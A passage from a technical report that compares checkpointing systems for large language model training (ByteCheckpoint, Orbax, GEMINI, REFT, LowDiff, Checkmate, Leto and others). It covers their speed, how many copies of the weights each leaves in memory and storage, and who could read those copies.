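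ZeRO complicates this because it flattens tensors into a long row of numbers before dividing them. If it splits a matrix of three rows and two columns into equal halves, the first half contains the first row and one number from the second. Those three numbers don't form a rectangle, so a single starting point and size can't describe them. ByteCheckpoint records them as two small rectangles. PyTorch's software instead had the GPUs exchange pieces to rebuild whole tensors. For a 13B model on 32 GPUs, this took 4.1 seconds, while recording rectangles took 0.2 seconds.

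Orbax also reshards during loading, but it can read more than it needs. It stores each array in rectangular chunks, normally one per shard. If a GPU in the new layout needs only a quarter of a chunk, its machine reads the whole chunk and discards the rest. Gaffney and colleagues fixed this by storing smaller chunks, of about 32 MiB. Loading a 70B model from one 128-device layout into another then took 13 seconds instead of 45. For runs with many replicas, Orbax can read the checkpoint into one replica and broadcast it to the rest. In their simulation with 32 replicas, this cut loading time from 231 seconds to 47.

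### How fast is ByteCheckpoint?

Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint on a 4B video model and with Megatron's checkpointing software on a 70B text model. Each run trained for 500 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100, then resumed in the same layout and in a different one. All three tools saved to HDFS, after ByteDance added HDFS support to the two older ones. The figures below cover only the weights and optimizer state, because the older tools could not reshard the data loader's state.

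| Model and GPUs | Method | Training paused | Whole save | Load, same layout | Load, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 32 GPUs | PyTorch | 16.3 s | 87 s | 50 s | 75 s |
| 4B, 32 GPUs | ByteCheckpoint | 0.5 s | 27 s | 12 s | 16 s |
| 4B, 128 GPUs | PyTorch | 61.4 s | 236 s | 106 s | 91 s |
| 4B, 128 GPUs | ByteCheckpoint | 0.4 s | 24 s | 12 s | 14 s |
| 70B, 2,400 GPUs | Megatron | 4.7 s | 29 s | 70 s | 126 s |
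| 70B, 2,400 GPUs | ByteCheckpoint | 0.4 s | 13 s | 49 s | 62 s |
| 70B, 4,800 GPUs | Megatron | 4.7 s | 76 s | 124 s | 65 s |
| 70B, 4,800 GPUs | ByteCheckpoint | 0.4 s | 9 s | 64 s | 54 s |

In the paper's tests, ByteCheckpoint shortened the pause by a factor of 54 on average. That average depends heavily on the 4B model with 128 GPUs, where the factor was 162 because PyTorch spent so long rebuilding tensors. For the 70B model, the factor was 12 or 13. At one save every 10 minutes, Megatron's pause would take up 0.8 percent of training time and ByteCheckpoint's less than 0.1 percent.

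Wan and colleagues also estimate that ByteCheckpoint raised the share of productive training time for the 70B model from 35 to 40 percent on 2,400 GPUs, and from 31 to 40 percent on 4,800. These shares are low because the calculation assumes a failure in every 100 steps. Real runs fail much less often, so they would gain much less. PyTorch has also improved since the version they tested, for example by adding its own plan caching.

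Restoring the data loader can slow down a restart more than restoring the model does. When the 70B run moved from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs, loading took 62 seconds without the data loader's state and 401 seconds with it. The loader keeps buffers of text it has read but not yet used, and ByteCheckpoint has to divide them among the new replicas without losing or repeating any text.

In production, the 405B run on 8,960 GPUs paused for 0.59 seconds per save. The whole save took 51 seconds and loading took 129. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint would be about 5.7 TB, so the run uploaded it at roughly 110 GB per second, or 1 percent of the speed that ByteDance reports for its storage. Something other than storage speed evidently limited the save, perhaps serialization or handling so many files. This run has no baseline, but ByteDance's older software took about 200 seconds to save a 175B model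 from 4,096 GPUs.

Gaffney and colleagues got quite different results with a cloud bucket when they tested Orbax against PyTorch, using Llama 3.1 405B on 64 A100 GPUs and Google Cloud Storage. The background part of a save took a median of 173 seconds with Orbax and 595 with PyTorch, and loading took 117 seconds with Orbax and 170 with PyTorch. Orbax paused training for longer, 12.8 seconds against 7.9, which they attribute to the JAX framework's copying from GPU to host memory. With so few GPUs, each machine had far more to write than in ByteDance's run, so these tests are weak evidence of which storage system is faster.

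### One file, several physical copies

A checkpoint listed once in a directory usually has more than one copy on disk, because storage systems keep extra data in case a drive or server fails. HDFS normally stores three replicas of each block. The writer sends the block to one DataNode, which passes it to a second as it arrives, and the second passes it to a third. By default, the first replica goes to a server in the writer's own rack and the other two go to different servers in another rack. A 5.7 TB checkpoint would be split into more than 40,000 blocks and, with three replicas of each, would take up 17 TB.

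HDFS can use erasure coding instead. The scheme enabled by default computes three parity blocks from every six data blocks, and any six of the nine are enough to rebuild the data. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Erasure Coding*, a six-block file takes up 18 blocks with replication and 9 with erasure coding. The same 5.7 TB checkpoint would take up about 8.5 TB, with each group of nine blocks stored on nine different DataNodes.

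Wan and colleagues do not say whether ByteDance uses replication or erasure coding. Replication seems more likely for new checkpoints, because ByteCheckpoint joins sub-files in every save and erasure coding in Apache Hadoop does not fully support joining files. But ByteDance's rewritten version of Hadoop may not have that limit.

Cloud buckets work on the same principles:

| Service | Extra data | Where it is |
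|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage | erasure coding | at least two zones of a region, or two regions, depending on the bucket |
| Amazon S3, standard storage | redundant storage on several devices | at least three zones, each with one or more data centres |
| Azure Storage | three replicas in the primary region | one data centre, or three zones |

The table draws on Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*, AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* and Microsoft's *storage redundancy*. Google Cloud says it places the pieces of an object on separate servers with different power sources.

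Whether these physical copies matter depends on how an intruder gets the weights. Someone with a stolen password reads the file through the storage service and gets the same weights from one replica or three, so the file counts as one full copy. Someone who steals drives gets only the blocks on them, probably a small and scattered part of the model. With three replicas, the thief can find each block in three places. With erasure coding, the thief needs six of every nine blocks. If those are the six data blocks, they contain the weights in plain form unless the operator encrypts them.

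Copies that an administrator sets up on purpose, by contrast, can outlive the original. Google's cross-bucket replication copies new files into a second bucket, which has its own access rules and can belong to another company. If the owner deletes a checkpoint from the first bucket, the copy in the second stays. With versioning turned on, S3 keeps every earlier version of a file, so overwriting a checkpoint doesn't remove the old one. If an administrator has enabled the trash folder in HDFS, files that a user deletes from the command line stay there for a set period before HDFS removes them.

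### From solid-state drives to hard disks

ByteDance keeps new checkpoints on servers with solid-state drives, because evaluation jobs usually download them soon after the save. Downloads then drop unless something has gone wrong in training, such as a sudden rise in the model's error. When a file has gone unchanged for a set time, the system moves it to servers with hard disks and points the old file path to the new location, so users notice no difference except perhaps in speed.

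Ordinary HDFS can do something similar. According to Apache Hadoop's *Archival Storage, SSD & Memory*, an administrator can assign a folder to solid-state drives, ordinary disks or archive storage. Changing the assignment does not move existing blocks, so the administrator also has to run a tool that moves them, within the same server if possible and otherwise over the network.

The move frees the fast drives but does not reduce the number of checkpoints. ByteDance keeps all the files as a policy so that engineers can trace a model's history, whereas Google's customers may keep every backup because nobody has set a deletion rule. If 100 petabytes of raw space were available and HDFS kept three replicas, ByteDance's storage could hold nearly 6,000 checkpoints of the 405B model, each a full copy from a different step. The old path also still works after the move, so anyone with permission to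 read a new checkpoint can presumably still read it years later.

### Evaluation and post-training

Over six months, ByteDance counted the times that a job on its platform needed a checkpoint in a different layout:

| Reason for loading | Times |
|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 |
| Moving from one training stage to another | 13,080 |
| Evaluation | 19,844 |

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason better. The 34,794 loads that changed a checkpoint's layout come to about 190 a day, and only 5 percent were restarts of pre-training. Many jobs can load the same checkpoint, so the number of distinct stored copies may be smaller. The total also omits jobs that loaded a checkpoint without changing the layout.

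Each load still creates a temporary copy of the weights on the machines that run the job. These jobs tend to be smaller than the training run, so the copy is on fewer machines. The 405B model's 16-bit weights take up 810 GB, which would fit on two machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each, while each replica used 16 machines during training. Evaluation doesn't need the optimizer state, and an evaluation job can skip it because ByteCheckpoint stores it in separate files.

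#### What the older scripts left behind

Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance's engineers wrote scripts of up to 3,193 lines to change a checkpoint's layout. A separate job had to download the checkpoint, rearrange it and upload the result as a new checkpoint before training or evaluation could start. This took an average of 31 minutes for resumed training, 11 for a change of training stage and 10 for evaluation.

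Every such job therefore added another stored copy of the weights. The new files fitted only one layout, so other jobs often couldn't reuse them. If scripts had handled all 34,794 cases, they could have stored up to that many additional copies in six months, though the real number would have been lower because some jobs would have shared a converted checkpoint. With loading-time resharding, all of these jobs can read the original files. ByteCheckpoint can still export a checkpoint to Safetensors, a common format for sharing models, and each export is a new copy.

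#### A post-training run in detail

Post-training with reinforcement learning makes more copies because the model must produce answers during training. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a run at the data company Snowflake that trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to solve software engineering tasks. This released model has 125 billion parameters plus a frozen table of 51 billion more. One machine with eight B200 GPUs trained the model, and three more machines ran it to produce answers.

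After every step, which took 22 minutes on average, the training machine sent about 260 GB of 16-bit weights to the other three machines. Each of those three ran two copies of the model, with each copy on four GPUs, so together they held six full copies in GPU memory. The new weights overwrote the old ones. The training machine didn't send the frozen table because each machine already had it.

Every 15 steps, the run also saved two kinds of checkpoint. The first, for resuming training, was 923 GB and took about 70 seconds to save to the training machine's local drives. The second, for evaluating and running the model, was an export of about 225 GB of 16-bit weights in a standard format.

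At first, the export gathered the whole model in one process's host memory before writing it. Yao and He changed it to handle one layer at a time, and then to reuse some of the layers that the training machine was already preparing for the other three. These changes reduced the time that the two checkpoints together added to a step from 307 seconds to 102. They also reduced what the export kept in host memory from the whole model to four buffers of about 5 GB.

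The training machine kept the 32-bit weights in its host memory throughout the run because they did not fit on its GPUs along with everything else. After the first save, there were at least nine copies of the trained weights: six in GPU memory, one in host memory, one on the local drives and one in the export. The export would be the most convenient for a thief because it is ready to run and a quarter of the size of the other checkpoint. The original model was already public, so a thief would gain only the additional training, but a company that post-trained a secret model this way would have the same set of copies.

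## Can training recover with fewer or smaller copies?

Training can recover with less stored data than GEMINI uses, but most alternatives still keep at least one full copy of the weights outside GPU memory, and some add another. "Fewer copies" can mean fewer bytes, fewer complete sets of weights or fewer machines that hold them, and a design can reduce one of these without reducing the others. For example, leaving the optimizer state out of a checkpoint would shrink it from 14 bytes per parameter to 2, but someone who stole it could still run the model. Moving a full copy that is split across 16 machines onto one would leave fewer machines to guard, but an intruder would need to break into only that machine to get all the weights.

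The designers of these alternatives mostly wanted to save time, because sending copies between machines can slow training down.

### When does peer replication slow training?

In *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested GEMINI's method on synthetic versions of Llama 2, using 8 to 32 AMD GPUs. Sending the copies to other machines was especially slow, taking up to 6.63 times as long as a training step. The group is separate from GEMINI's developers and built a rival system, REFT.

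GEMINI's own test showed almost no slowdown, probably because each machine needed only 1.5 seconds of network time in a 62-second step. Han and colleagues had far less spare network time when they tested TierCheck with a 20-billion-parameter model on four machines. Each machine had about 61 GB of state, and a step took about 2.4 seconds. Sending 61 GB at the network's full speed of 200 Gbps also takes about 2.4 seconds, so copying the state at every step would have used the network's full capacity continuously.

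On larger clusters, each machine sends a smaller share of the checkpoint. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a step of Llama 3 405B took 4.58 seconds on 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs per machine, each machine's share of a 5.7 TB checkpoint would be under 3 GB, which takes about 0.06 seconds to send at 400 Gbps. In ByteDance's tests of a GEMINI-style method, the larger run slowed down less, which fits this pattern.

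This estimate assumes that the replicas divide the state among themselves. If they hold identical weights and each sends its copy to a peer, adding replicas doesn't reduce the traffic. The REFT tests used hybrid parallelism (combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism), where replicas hold identical weights, so some of the measured traffic may have been avoidable. Google's service, for example, pairs machines that already hold the same shard and sends nothing between them.

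### Two accounts of GEMINI's recovery

Han and colleagues also report that TierCheck recovers faster than GEMINI. For a GPT-2 model with 20 billion parameters, loading the checkpoint and redoing the lost work took:

| System | Software failure | Loss of a machine | Loss of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCheck | 8.8 s | 18.4 s | 23.9 s |
| GEMINI, as rebuilt for the test | 33.3 s | 33.3 s | 33.3 s |

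GEMINI's code is not public, so Han and colleagues wrote their own version. After any failure, it writes the checkpoints from host memory to the shared file system, and every machine then reads its shard back from there. But according to GEMINI's developers, each machine loads its shard from its own memory or a partner's. Han and colleagues describe GEMINI the same way in their table comparing existing systems. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) also describes GEMINI as loading checkpoints from another machine's memory.

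The detour through the file system makes GEMINI look slower after the two common kinds of failure. If it had loaded its checkpoint from memory as fast as TierCheck did, its recovery would have taken about 22 seconds after a software failure and 28 after the loss of a machine. TierCheck would still have been faster, but by factors of 2.5 and 1.5 instead of the reported 3.8 and 1.8. For the loss of a rack, the rebuilt version looks better than the original design would, because a power cut would erase all of the original's copies in memory and force the run back to a remote checkpoint up to three hours old.

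The comparison of saving times has a similar problem. TierCheck took about 3 seconds per save, and the rebuilt GEMINI took 14 to 17 seconds. Han and colleagues attribute GEMINI's time to slow disk writes, but the original GEMINI seldom writes to disk.

### Parity in place of a second copy

REFT avoids the network by using the replicas. If four machines each hold a whole replica of the model in GPU memory, any of them can back up any part of the weights without fetching it from another machine. REFT divides the weights into four shares, and each machine copies one share to its host memory. REFT can then protect the shares in three ways.

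In the simplest approach, each machine copies its own share and a second share that another machine is also saving, which doubles the amount each machine copies.

Parity takes less space. Each machine cuts its share into three pieces, and each piece goes into a parity block on a different one of the other three machines. The first machine, for example, stores its own share and one parity block, which its GPU computes by combining a piece from each of the other three shares:

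p = b ⊕ c ⊕ d

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself. If the machine that saved b fails, the others can recover that piece as p ⊕ c ⊕ d. Each parity block is a third as large as a share, so the four blocks together add a third of a full copy:

| What each of the four machines saves | Full copies' worth of data | Machines needed to rebuild the weights from host memory |
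|---|---|---|
| its own share | 1 | 4 |
| its own share and another | 2 | 2 |
| its own share and parity | 1⅓ | 3 |

In general, with m replicas, parity needs m/(m − 1) times the space of one copy, and an intruder who can read only host memory has to reach m − 1 machines. Parity therefore reduces both the amount of data and the risk from such an intruder, except with two replicas, where it takes as much space as a second copy. It protects against the loss of one machine in each group, but not against an intruder who can read GPU memory, because each of these four machines already holds the whole model there.

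The third way is for runs that use ZeRO stage 1, which leaves only one copy of each part of the optimizer state. Each machine keeps a second copy of another machine's part in host memory. After every step, the machine's CPU updates that copy using gradients from its own GPUs. This takes as much space as plain replication but needs no extra traffic between machines.

All three methods slow training very little. On 512 AMD GPUs, a Llama model with 34 billion parameters took 6.32 seconds per step with duplicate shares and 6.26 seconds without checkpointing. With the method for ZeRO, a step took 6.63 seconds, compared with 6.59 without checkpointing. REFT copies first while pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle, and only then during computation. In a smaller test on 128 GPUs, loading a 1.3-billion-parameter model took 0.75 seconds with parity and 9.27 seconds from network storage.

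REFT keeps one finished version of the training state and one in progress. With parity on four machines, the two versions together take up 2⅔ times the size of the state, compared with four times for GEMINI. Wang, Kang and colleagues put REFT's maximum at three times.

REFT still saves to network storage in case too many machines fail at once, but its developers estimate that it could do so much less often. For a system of 3,072 GPUs with six replicas, they calculate an interval of 16.22 days between saves, compared with half a day without REFT. Over 90 days, storage would receive five checkpoints instead of 180. They accept a 10 percent chance that the copies in memory are lost before the next save, in which case the run would lose up to 16 days of work. They also assume that machines fail independently, and acknowledge that real failure rates may be higher than the ones they used.

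### Saving gradients between full checkpoints

A system could also save only what has changed since the last checkpoint. This doesn't help by itself for a language model, because the optimizer changes nearly every weight at every step, so the differences take up as much space as a full checkpoint.

*Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LowDiff, a system that avoids this by saving the gradients. The optimizer computes each update from the gradients and its own state, so an old checkpoint and all the gradients since then are enough to repeat the updates. A gradient has one number per weight, whereas a full checkpoint in the paper's setup has three (the weight and Adam's two averages). LowDiff is for runs that already compress gradients before sending them between GPUs, for example by keeping only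 the largest 1 percent. It saves the same compressed gradients, so it has nothing further to compute.

To recover, the run loads the last full checkpoint, called the base, and applies the saved gradients in order. This skips the forward and backward passes, which take most of the time in a step. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, loading the base took 15 seconds and repeating a step in full took 2.1 seconds. Applying a saved gradient took about 0.14 seconds, because the system could read one gradient while it applied another. Recovering 50 lost steps would therefore take about 22 seconds instead of 120, which is consistent with the 80 percent reduction that Yao and colleagues measured.

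For a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters, LowDiff stored 541 MB, while a full checkpoint took 8.7 GB. Saving at every step slowed training by 2.4 to 3.1 percent across eight models.

The saved gradients aren't a copy of the weights, and a thief couldn't run a model from them alone. But recovery always needs a base, which is a full copy. A thief who took only the base would get a model a few dozen steps old, which is hardly worse than the latest one.

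#### TierCheck's version is only approximate

TierCheck also saves compressed gradients, but the training run itself uses uncompressed ones. For large tensors, TierCheck saves only about 1 percent of the gradient's values. Recovery therefore applies different updates from those in the original run, and the recovered weights differ slightly from the lost ones. LowDiff avoids this problem, but the whole run has to train on compressed gradients. When Yao and colleagues compared LowDiff's recovered model with the original, they found no difference in any weight or optimizer value. In their test, training on compressed gradients raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.42 to 15.70.

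Han and colleagues list TierCheck's recovery as exact in one table, but elsewhere they acknowledge it doesn't reproduce every bit. As evidence that this is harmless, they fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model, interrupting training about every 3,000 steps, and its error stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run. They argue that larger models should tolerate the compression even better, but they did not test this.

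#### What TierCheck stores

By default, TierCheck saves a base every 50 steps and gradients in batches of five steps. It sends both to host memory, to a neighbouring machine and to remote storage. The neighbour is in the same rack because Han and colleagues consider rack failures rare enough to rely on remote storage alone for recovery. TierCheck sends a base to the neighbour in pieces of up to 256 MiB, spread over the steps before the next base.

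For the 20-billion-parameter model, a base took up 228 GiB and each step's gradients about 2.3 GiB, so 50 steps of gradients add up to half a base. The four machines together used between 228 and 912 GiB of host memory. The maximum is four times the size of a base, the same multiple as GEMINI's. It would be accounted for if memory briefly held three bases (the old one, its replica and the new one) and two 50-step sets of gradients. So although each save is small, TierCheck's peak memory use is about the same as that of a system that makes plain copies, and it holds perhaps three full copies of the weights instead of four.

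The larger saving is in remote storage. TierCheck deletes old versions once every machine's part of a new base has arrived there, and in the measurements remote storage held one base, or briefly two. A conventional system that deleted nothing had stored five bases by step 100. TierCheck's written deletion rules mention old bases only in the machines' memory, but measured remote storage use fell back to one base, so TierCheck evidently deletes them there too.

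### A second copy that follows the training run

Gradients can also keep a complete copy of the model up to date. LowDiff+, Yao and colleagues' version for runs that don't compress their gradients, keeps the weights and optimizer state in host memory, where the CPU applies each step's gradients to them. The GPUs send only a third as much data as they would for a full copy, but the full copy takes up host memory throughout the run. With the 4-billion-parameter model, LowDiff+ also wrote the whole state to a local drive every five steps. It recovers from memory in 7.1 seconds if only the training process crashes, but has to use the last version on the drive if the machine fails.

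Checkmate, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps the second copy on separate machines without GPUs. Data-parallel replicas have to exchange gradients at every step anyway, so a network switch can copy them on the way:

1. The training machines mark each piece of the final gradients once per step.
2. The switch delivers the marked data as usual and sends a duplicate to the CPU machines.
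3. The CPU machines apply the gradients to their own copy of the weights and optimizer state, using the same optimizer as the training run.

The training GPUs do no extra copying. In tests with 12 training machines and up to four CPU machines, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that training ran as fast as without checkpoints, even though the second copy was updated after every step. To check the copy, they stopped a run at every other step and restored it from the copy on the CPU machine. The error followed the same curve as in an uninterrupted run.

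They also report training 2.2 times as fast as with GEMINI on average when both save at every step. Some of that advantage comes from their version of GEMINI using ZeRO stage 3, which adds communication to each step, rather than from checkpointing.

Checkmate always keeps one extra full copy, which fits on very few machines when the model is small. A single CPU machine was enough for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and anyone who broke into it would get all the weights and optimizer state from the latest step. Two machines were enough for 13 billion parameters. For Llama 3 405B, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate 166,000 machine-hours of CPU time, or about 128 machines over 54 days. Each replica in that run would have filled only 16 GPU machines, so at this scale the extra copy would be harder to collect than the ones in GPU memory.

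The design does not yet work with FSDP or ZeRO, which many large training runs use. GPUs exchange gradients and weights in a different pattern under those methods, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave support for that pattern to future work.

### Recovering without reading a checkpoint

A run with several replicas may not need a further copy. When a machine fails, its replacement can get the missing state from the same part of another replica, as in Meta's method. Amazon offers this kind of recovery on HyperPod as "checkpointless training". Just-in-time checkpointing, published in 2024, also relies on replicas, but saves a checkpoint only after it detects a failure.

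These methods need a surviving copy of all the training state, including the optimizer state. Kim and colleagues point out that just-in-time checkpointing can't be used when ZeRO or FSDP divides the optimizer state among the replicas, because each part then exists only once. An operator can instead divide the state only within each replica, so that every replica has all of it. This avoids backup copies in host memory but uses more GPU memory.

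Checkpointless training still needs full checkpoints in remote storage, because no replica can supply the missing state if a power cut stops the whole cluster or every machine with a particular shard fails. The operator can keep fewer of these checkpoints if such failures are rare.

#### Leto

Leto is designed to recover without replicas when a training process stops but the GPU still works, for instance after a temporary network fault. Kim and colleagues cite two estimates of how common such failures are. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of a 256-GPU system put the share at 73 percent.

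The contents of GPU memory are normally lost when the process that owns them ends. With Leto, a separate program owns the memory that holds the weights and optimizer state, so they stay in place when the training process fails. A standby process on the same machine, which has already done most of its setup, then takes over. If the failure came during the forward or backward pass, training repeats that step.

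A failure during the optimizer's update is harder to repair because some weights have been updated and others have not. Leto updates the weights in small chunks and keeps the previous values of the current chunk. The standby process restores that chunk and finishes the update from there.

Some failures come from memory errors that make part of the GPU's memory unreadable. To repair these without a second set of weights, Leto keeps parity data in host memory, with 17 blocks of parity for every 1,024 blocks of state. The parity data is 1.7 percent of the state's size. It can repair up to 16 lost blocks in each group but is far too small to rebuild the model.

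Leto recovered a 49-billion-parameter model on 64 A100 GPUs in 19 seconds. GEMINI took 127 seconds, or 88 with a standby machine prepared in advance. Leto's protection made training steps 0.6 percent longer in a test with a smaller model.

If hardware is lost, Leto falls back on an ordinary system such as GEMINI, so it keeps all of that system's copies, but the operator can take full checkpoints less often. In a test where every failure left the hardware working, the best interval between full checkpoints for the 49-billion-parameter model rose from 11 steps to 32. The longer interval would leave the same number of copies in host memory but fewer in storage that keeps every version.

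#### CheckFree

CheckFree (2026), a method for runs that use pipeline parallelism, stores no recovery copy. If the machines that hold some of the layers fail, CheckFree replaces those layers with a weighted average of the neighbouring ones, and training continues. The new layers only approximate the old ones, so the model has to relearn some of what it lost. Han and colleagues note that the method was not designed for failures of several machines at once.

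### Testing different methods on the same cluster

The developers of each system chose their own models, hardware and competitors, so their results are hard to compare. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, tested eight general methods on the same eight V100 GPUs, in two machines. They did not test REFT, TierCheck, LowDiff, Checkmate or Leto, or any method that uses parity or saved gradients. Their results do show what plain copying costs under equal conditions. These are for a small image model with 205 MB of state, trained with data parallelism:

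| Method | Added training time | Time to restore | Steps repeated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disk, every 100 steps | 0.5% | 0.16 s | 50 |
| One peer's memory, every 100 steps | 3.8% | 0.02 s | 50 |
| Two peers' memory, every 100 steps | 6.8% | 0.02 s | 50 |
| One peer's memory, every step | 372% | 0.02 s | 0.5 |
| Only after a warning of failure | none | 0.90 s | about 0 |

The last method is also just-in-time checkpointing, but unlike the one above, it saves before the failure. It needs about a second's warning, so it can't help with a sudden crash.

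Saving to disk delayed training less than saving to a peer's memory, but this test provides little evidence about GEMINI, which sends small pieces between GPUs during idle periods. In the peer method tested, all eight GPUs had to stop and exchange copies, whereas in the disk method one GPU wrote to disk while the other seven kept training. Each exchange ran at about 500 MB per second, although the same network carried training data at 9.7 GB per second. Because every GPU held the same model, the exchanges also appear to have left eight identical full copies in host memory, where one would have been enough.

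Peer copying slowed training far more when each GPU held 2.5 to 2.7 GB of state. It added 176 percent to training time with tensor parallelism but only 14 percent when the run combined three kinds of parallelism. The copies took about as long in both cases, but each step lasted 33 milliseconds in the first and 372 in the second. Step length had the same effect in the GEMINI comparisons.

Aljbab and Barrak calculated most of their restore times from the size of the state and the speed of the hardware. They directly observed training continue or recover in only 10 of the 142 combinations of training method, recovery method and failure pattern they report. In a separate check, real restores took 20 to 120 percent longer than calculated. The order of the methods by speed probably holds, since loading from disk was still much slower than loading from memory.

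The time to restore a copy mattered much less than the time to detect the failure. In the six setups that stopped after a crash, the surviving GPUs waited about 600 seconds for the failed one, because that is PyTorch's default timeout. When Aljbab and Barrak set the timeout to 30 seconds in one of these setups, the surviving GPUs detected the failure after 30 seconds. This change saved far more time than any choice of where to keep the checkpoint, and it added no copies.

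More copies did not help when two GPUs failed together. Each checkpoint was in the memory of two peers, so a usable copy should have survived, but the run stopped because the remaining GPUs could not form a new group.

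## Who can read the copies, and what is left after a failure or the end of a job?

How easily someone could steal a copy of the weights depends on which programs and accounts can read it, whether it is encrypted, and who controls the key. These factors differ between tiers and change when a machine fails or a job ends.

### GPU memory and host memory

A training process can read the state on its own GPU, and anyone who controls the machine's operating system can generally read the state on all of its GPUs. On a rented machine, the provider's hypervisor (the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines) also has access. Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights normally sit unencrypted in host memory, where the hypervisor, the host's operating system or someone with physical access could read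 them. They mainly discuss models in use, but a staged checkpoint sits in the same memory.

Asynchronous saving adds more programs to that list, such as PyTorch's optional background process, Google's Replicator and the program that manages checkpoint memory for Amazon's service.

LMCache's *SageMaker Hyperpod* explains that Amazon's program can also be used as a cache for models that are answering requests. LMCache's software connects to the program through memory shared with the host and over the machine's network address, and doesn't encrypt that connection by default. Checkpoints may be transferred differently. AWS describes how its checkpointing service replicates data, but not whether the copies in memory are encrypted or which other programs on the machine can read them.

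Some processors encrypt everything they write to host memory. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists Amazon's Graviton chips from the second generation on and several generations of Intel and AMD server chips. The encryption protects the data from someone who removes the memory modules, but not from an intruder who controls the operating system, because the processor decrypts the data for any software that is allowed to read it.

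### Peers and local drives

Amazon's service sends its peer copies by RDMA, which lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), a repost of AWS's announcement. This traffic bypasses the operating system, so the operating system's encryption tools can't protect it. AWS's *Data protection*, a guide for high-performance clusters, says the network hardware encrypts it instead on supported machines, with no loss of speed.

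The supported types include Amazon's machines with A100, H100 and B200 GPUs. Both machines must be in the same region and on the same or linked private networks, and the traffic can't pass through a device such as a load balancer. Google Cloud's guide to Multi-Tier Checkpointing does not mention encryption of peer transfers or RAM disks, though Google's general network protections may cover the transfers.

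Encryption in transit protects a shard only until it reaches the peer machine. After that, the copy is as readable as any other data in the peer's memory, so the peer's administrators and programs can reach it too.

On Amazon's machines, a hardware module encrypts the local NVMe drives. Each drive volume has its own key, which never leaves the module and which AWS staff can't access. Customers can't turn this encryption off or supply their own key. Someone who stole a drive couldn't read its data, but the files appear unencrypted to programs running on the machine. A company that owns its cluster has to provide the same protection itself, for example by buying self-encrypting drives.

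### The backup bucket

Cloud providers control access to a bucket through roles, which are named sets of permissions. An administrator gives a role to a person or a service account, which is an identity that programs use.

Google's checkpointing driver, which includes the Replicator, runs on every training machine under one service account. Google Cloud tells customers to give that account the Storage Object User role (an object is a stored file) on the whole backup bucket. The table compares this role with three others in Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*.

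| Role | Read and list objects | Create objects | Change or delete objects | Restore deleted objects | Set objects' access or retention rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Viewer | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Object Creator | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Object User | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Object Admin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Object User also lets the account move objects, manage folders and handle multipart uploads. The remaining permissions are minor, such as writing monitoring data and looking up the project. The role does not let the account delete the bucket or change its settings.

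This access undoes much of the benefit of spreading out the shards. In MaxText's 70-billion-parameter example, an intruder would have to read the RAM disks of 32 machines to collect the weights. But the driver's account on any one of those machines can read every backup in the bucket, including those of any other runs that share it, and each backup is a full copy.

The role also lets the account change or delete backups, which the service never does. The Object Viewer and Object Creator roles together would let the account read and add backups but not delete them. However, Google's guide doesn't include that combination, and the driver may need the other permissions to write its files. An administrator could instead set a retention rule on the bucket. The driver's account can't override this rule, so the backups would be protected from deletion, but each full copy would be kept for longer.

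If the bucket keeps deleted files for a grace period, the driver's account can use its restore permission to recover a deleted backup until that period ends.

An optional step in the guide gives the Compute Engine default service account read access to the backups. Virtual machines in a Google Cloud project often use this account unless someone chooses another, so the step could let machines unrelated to training read them. A separate account for the jobs that need to read checkpoints would be safer.

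AWS has the customer give the training pod (the group of containers in which Kubernetes runs the training program) permission to read and write S3. The training program, including any third-party library it loads, can therefore reach the bucket directly, whereas in Google's design only the driver needs that access. But the customer writes the permissions and could limit each job to its own folder.

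#### Why encryption in the bucket doesn't protect the staged copy

Google and Amazon both encrypt the files in their buckets by default, and both let customers control the keys through a key-management service. This encryption at rest protects the weights if someone steals drives from the data centre. However, the service decrypts files when an authorised account requests them, so a thief with that account's credentials gets usable weights. AWS notes in its guide for high-performance clusters that a cluster's users can decrypt stored data through the permissions attached to the cluster. It suggests separate clusters with separate keys for groups that should not see each other's data.

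The storage service can encrypt only the data that reaches it. By then, the GPU has already copied the weights to host memory unencrypted, and the upload does not change that copy. If the buffer is cached, the unencrypted copy stays in host memory after the upload finishes.

An operator could encrypt each shard on the training machine before uploading it. This would keep the weights from the storage provider and from anyone who had only the bucket's credentials. But the software needs the unencrypted shard in memory to encrypt it and the key to restore the run, so someone who controls the machine might obtain both.

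### What confidential computing adds, and what it costs

Confidential computing protects data in memory from the owner of the machine. With Intel's version, TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to GPUs and encrypts data passing between the CPU and a GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. Before sending anything secret, the customer can check a signed record of the software the machine loaded, a step called attestation.

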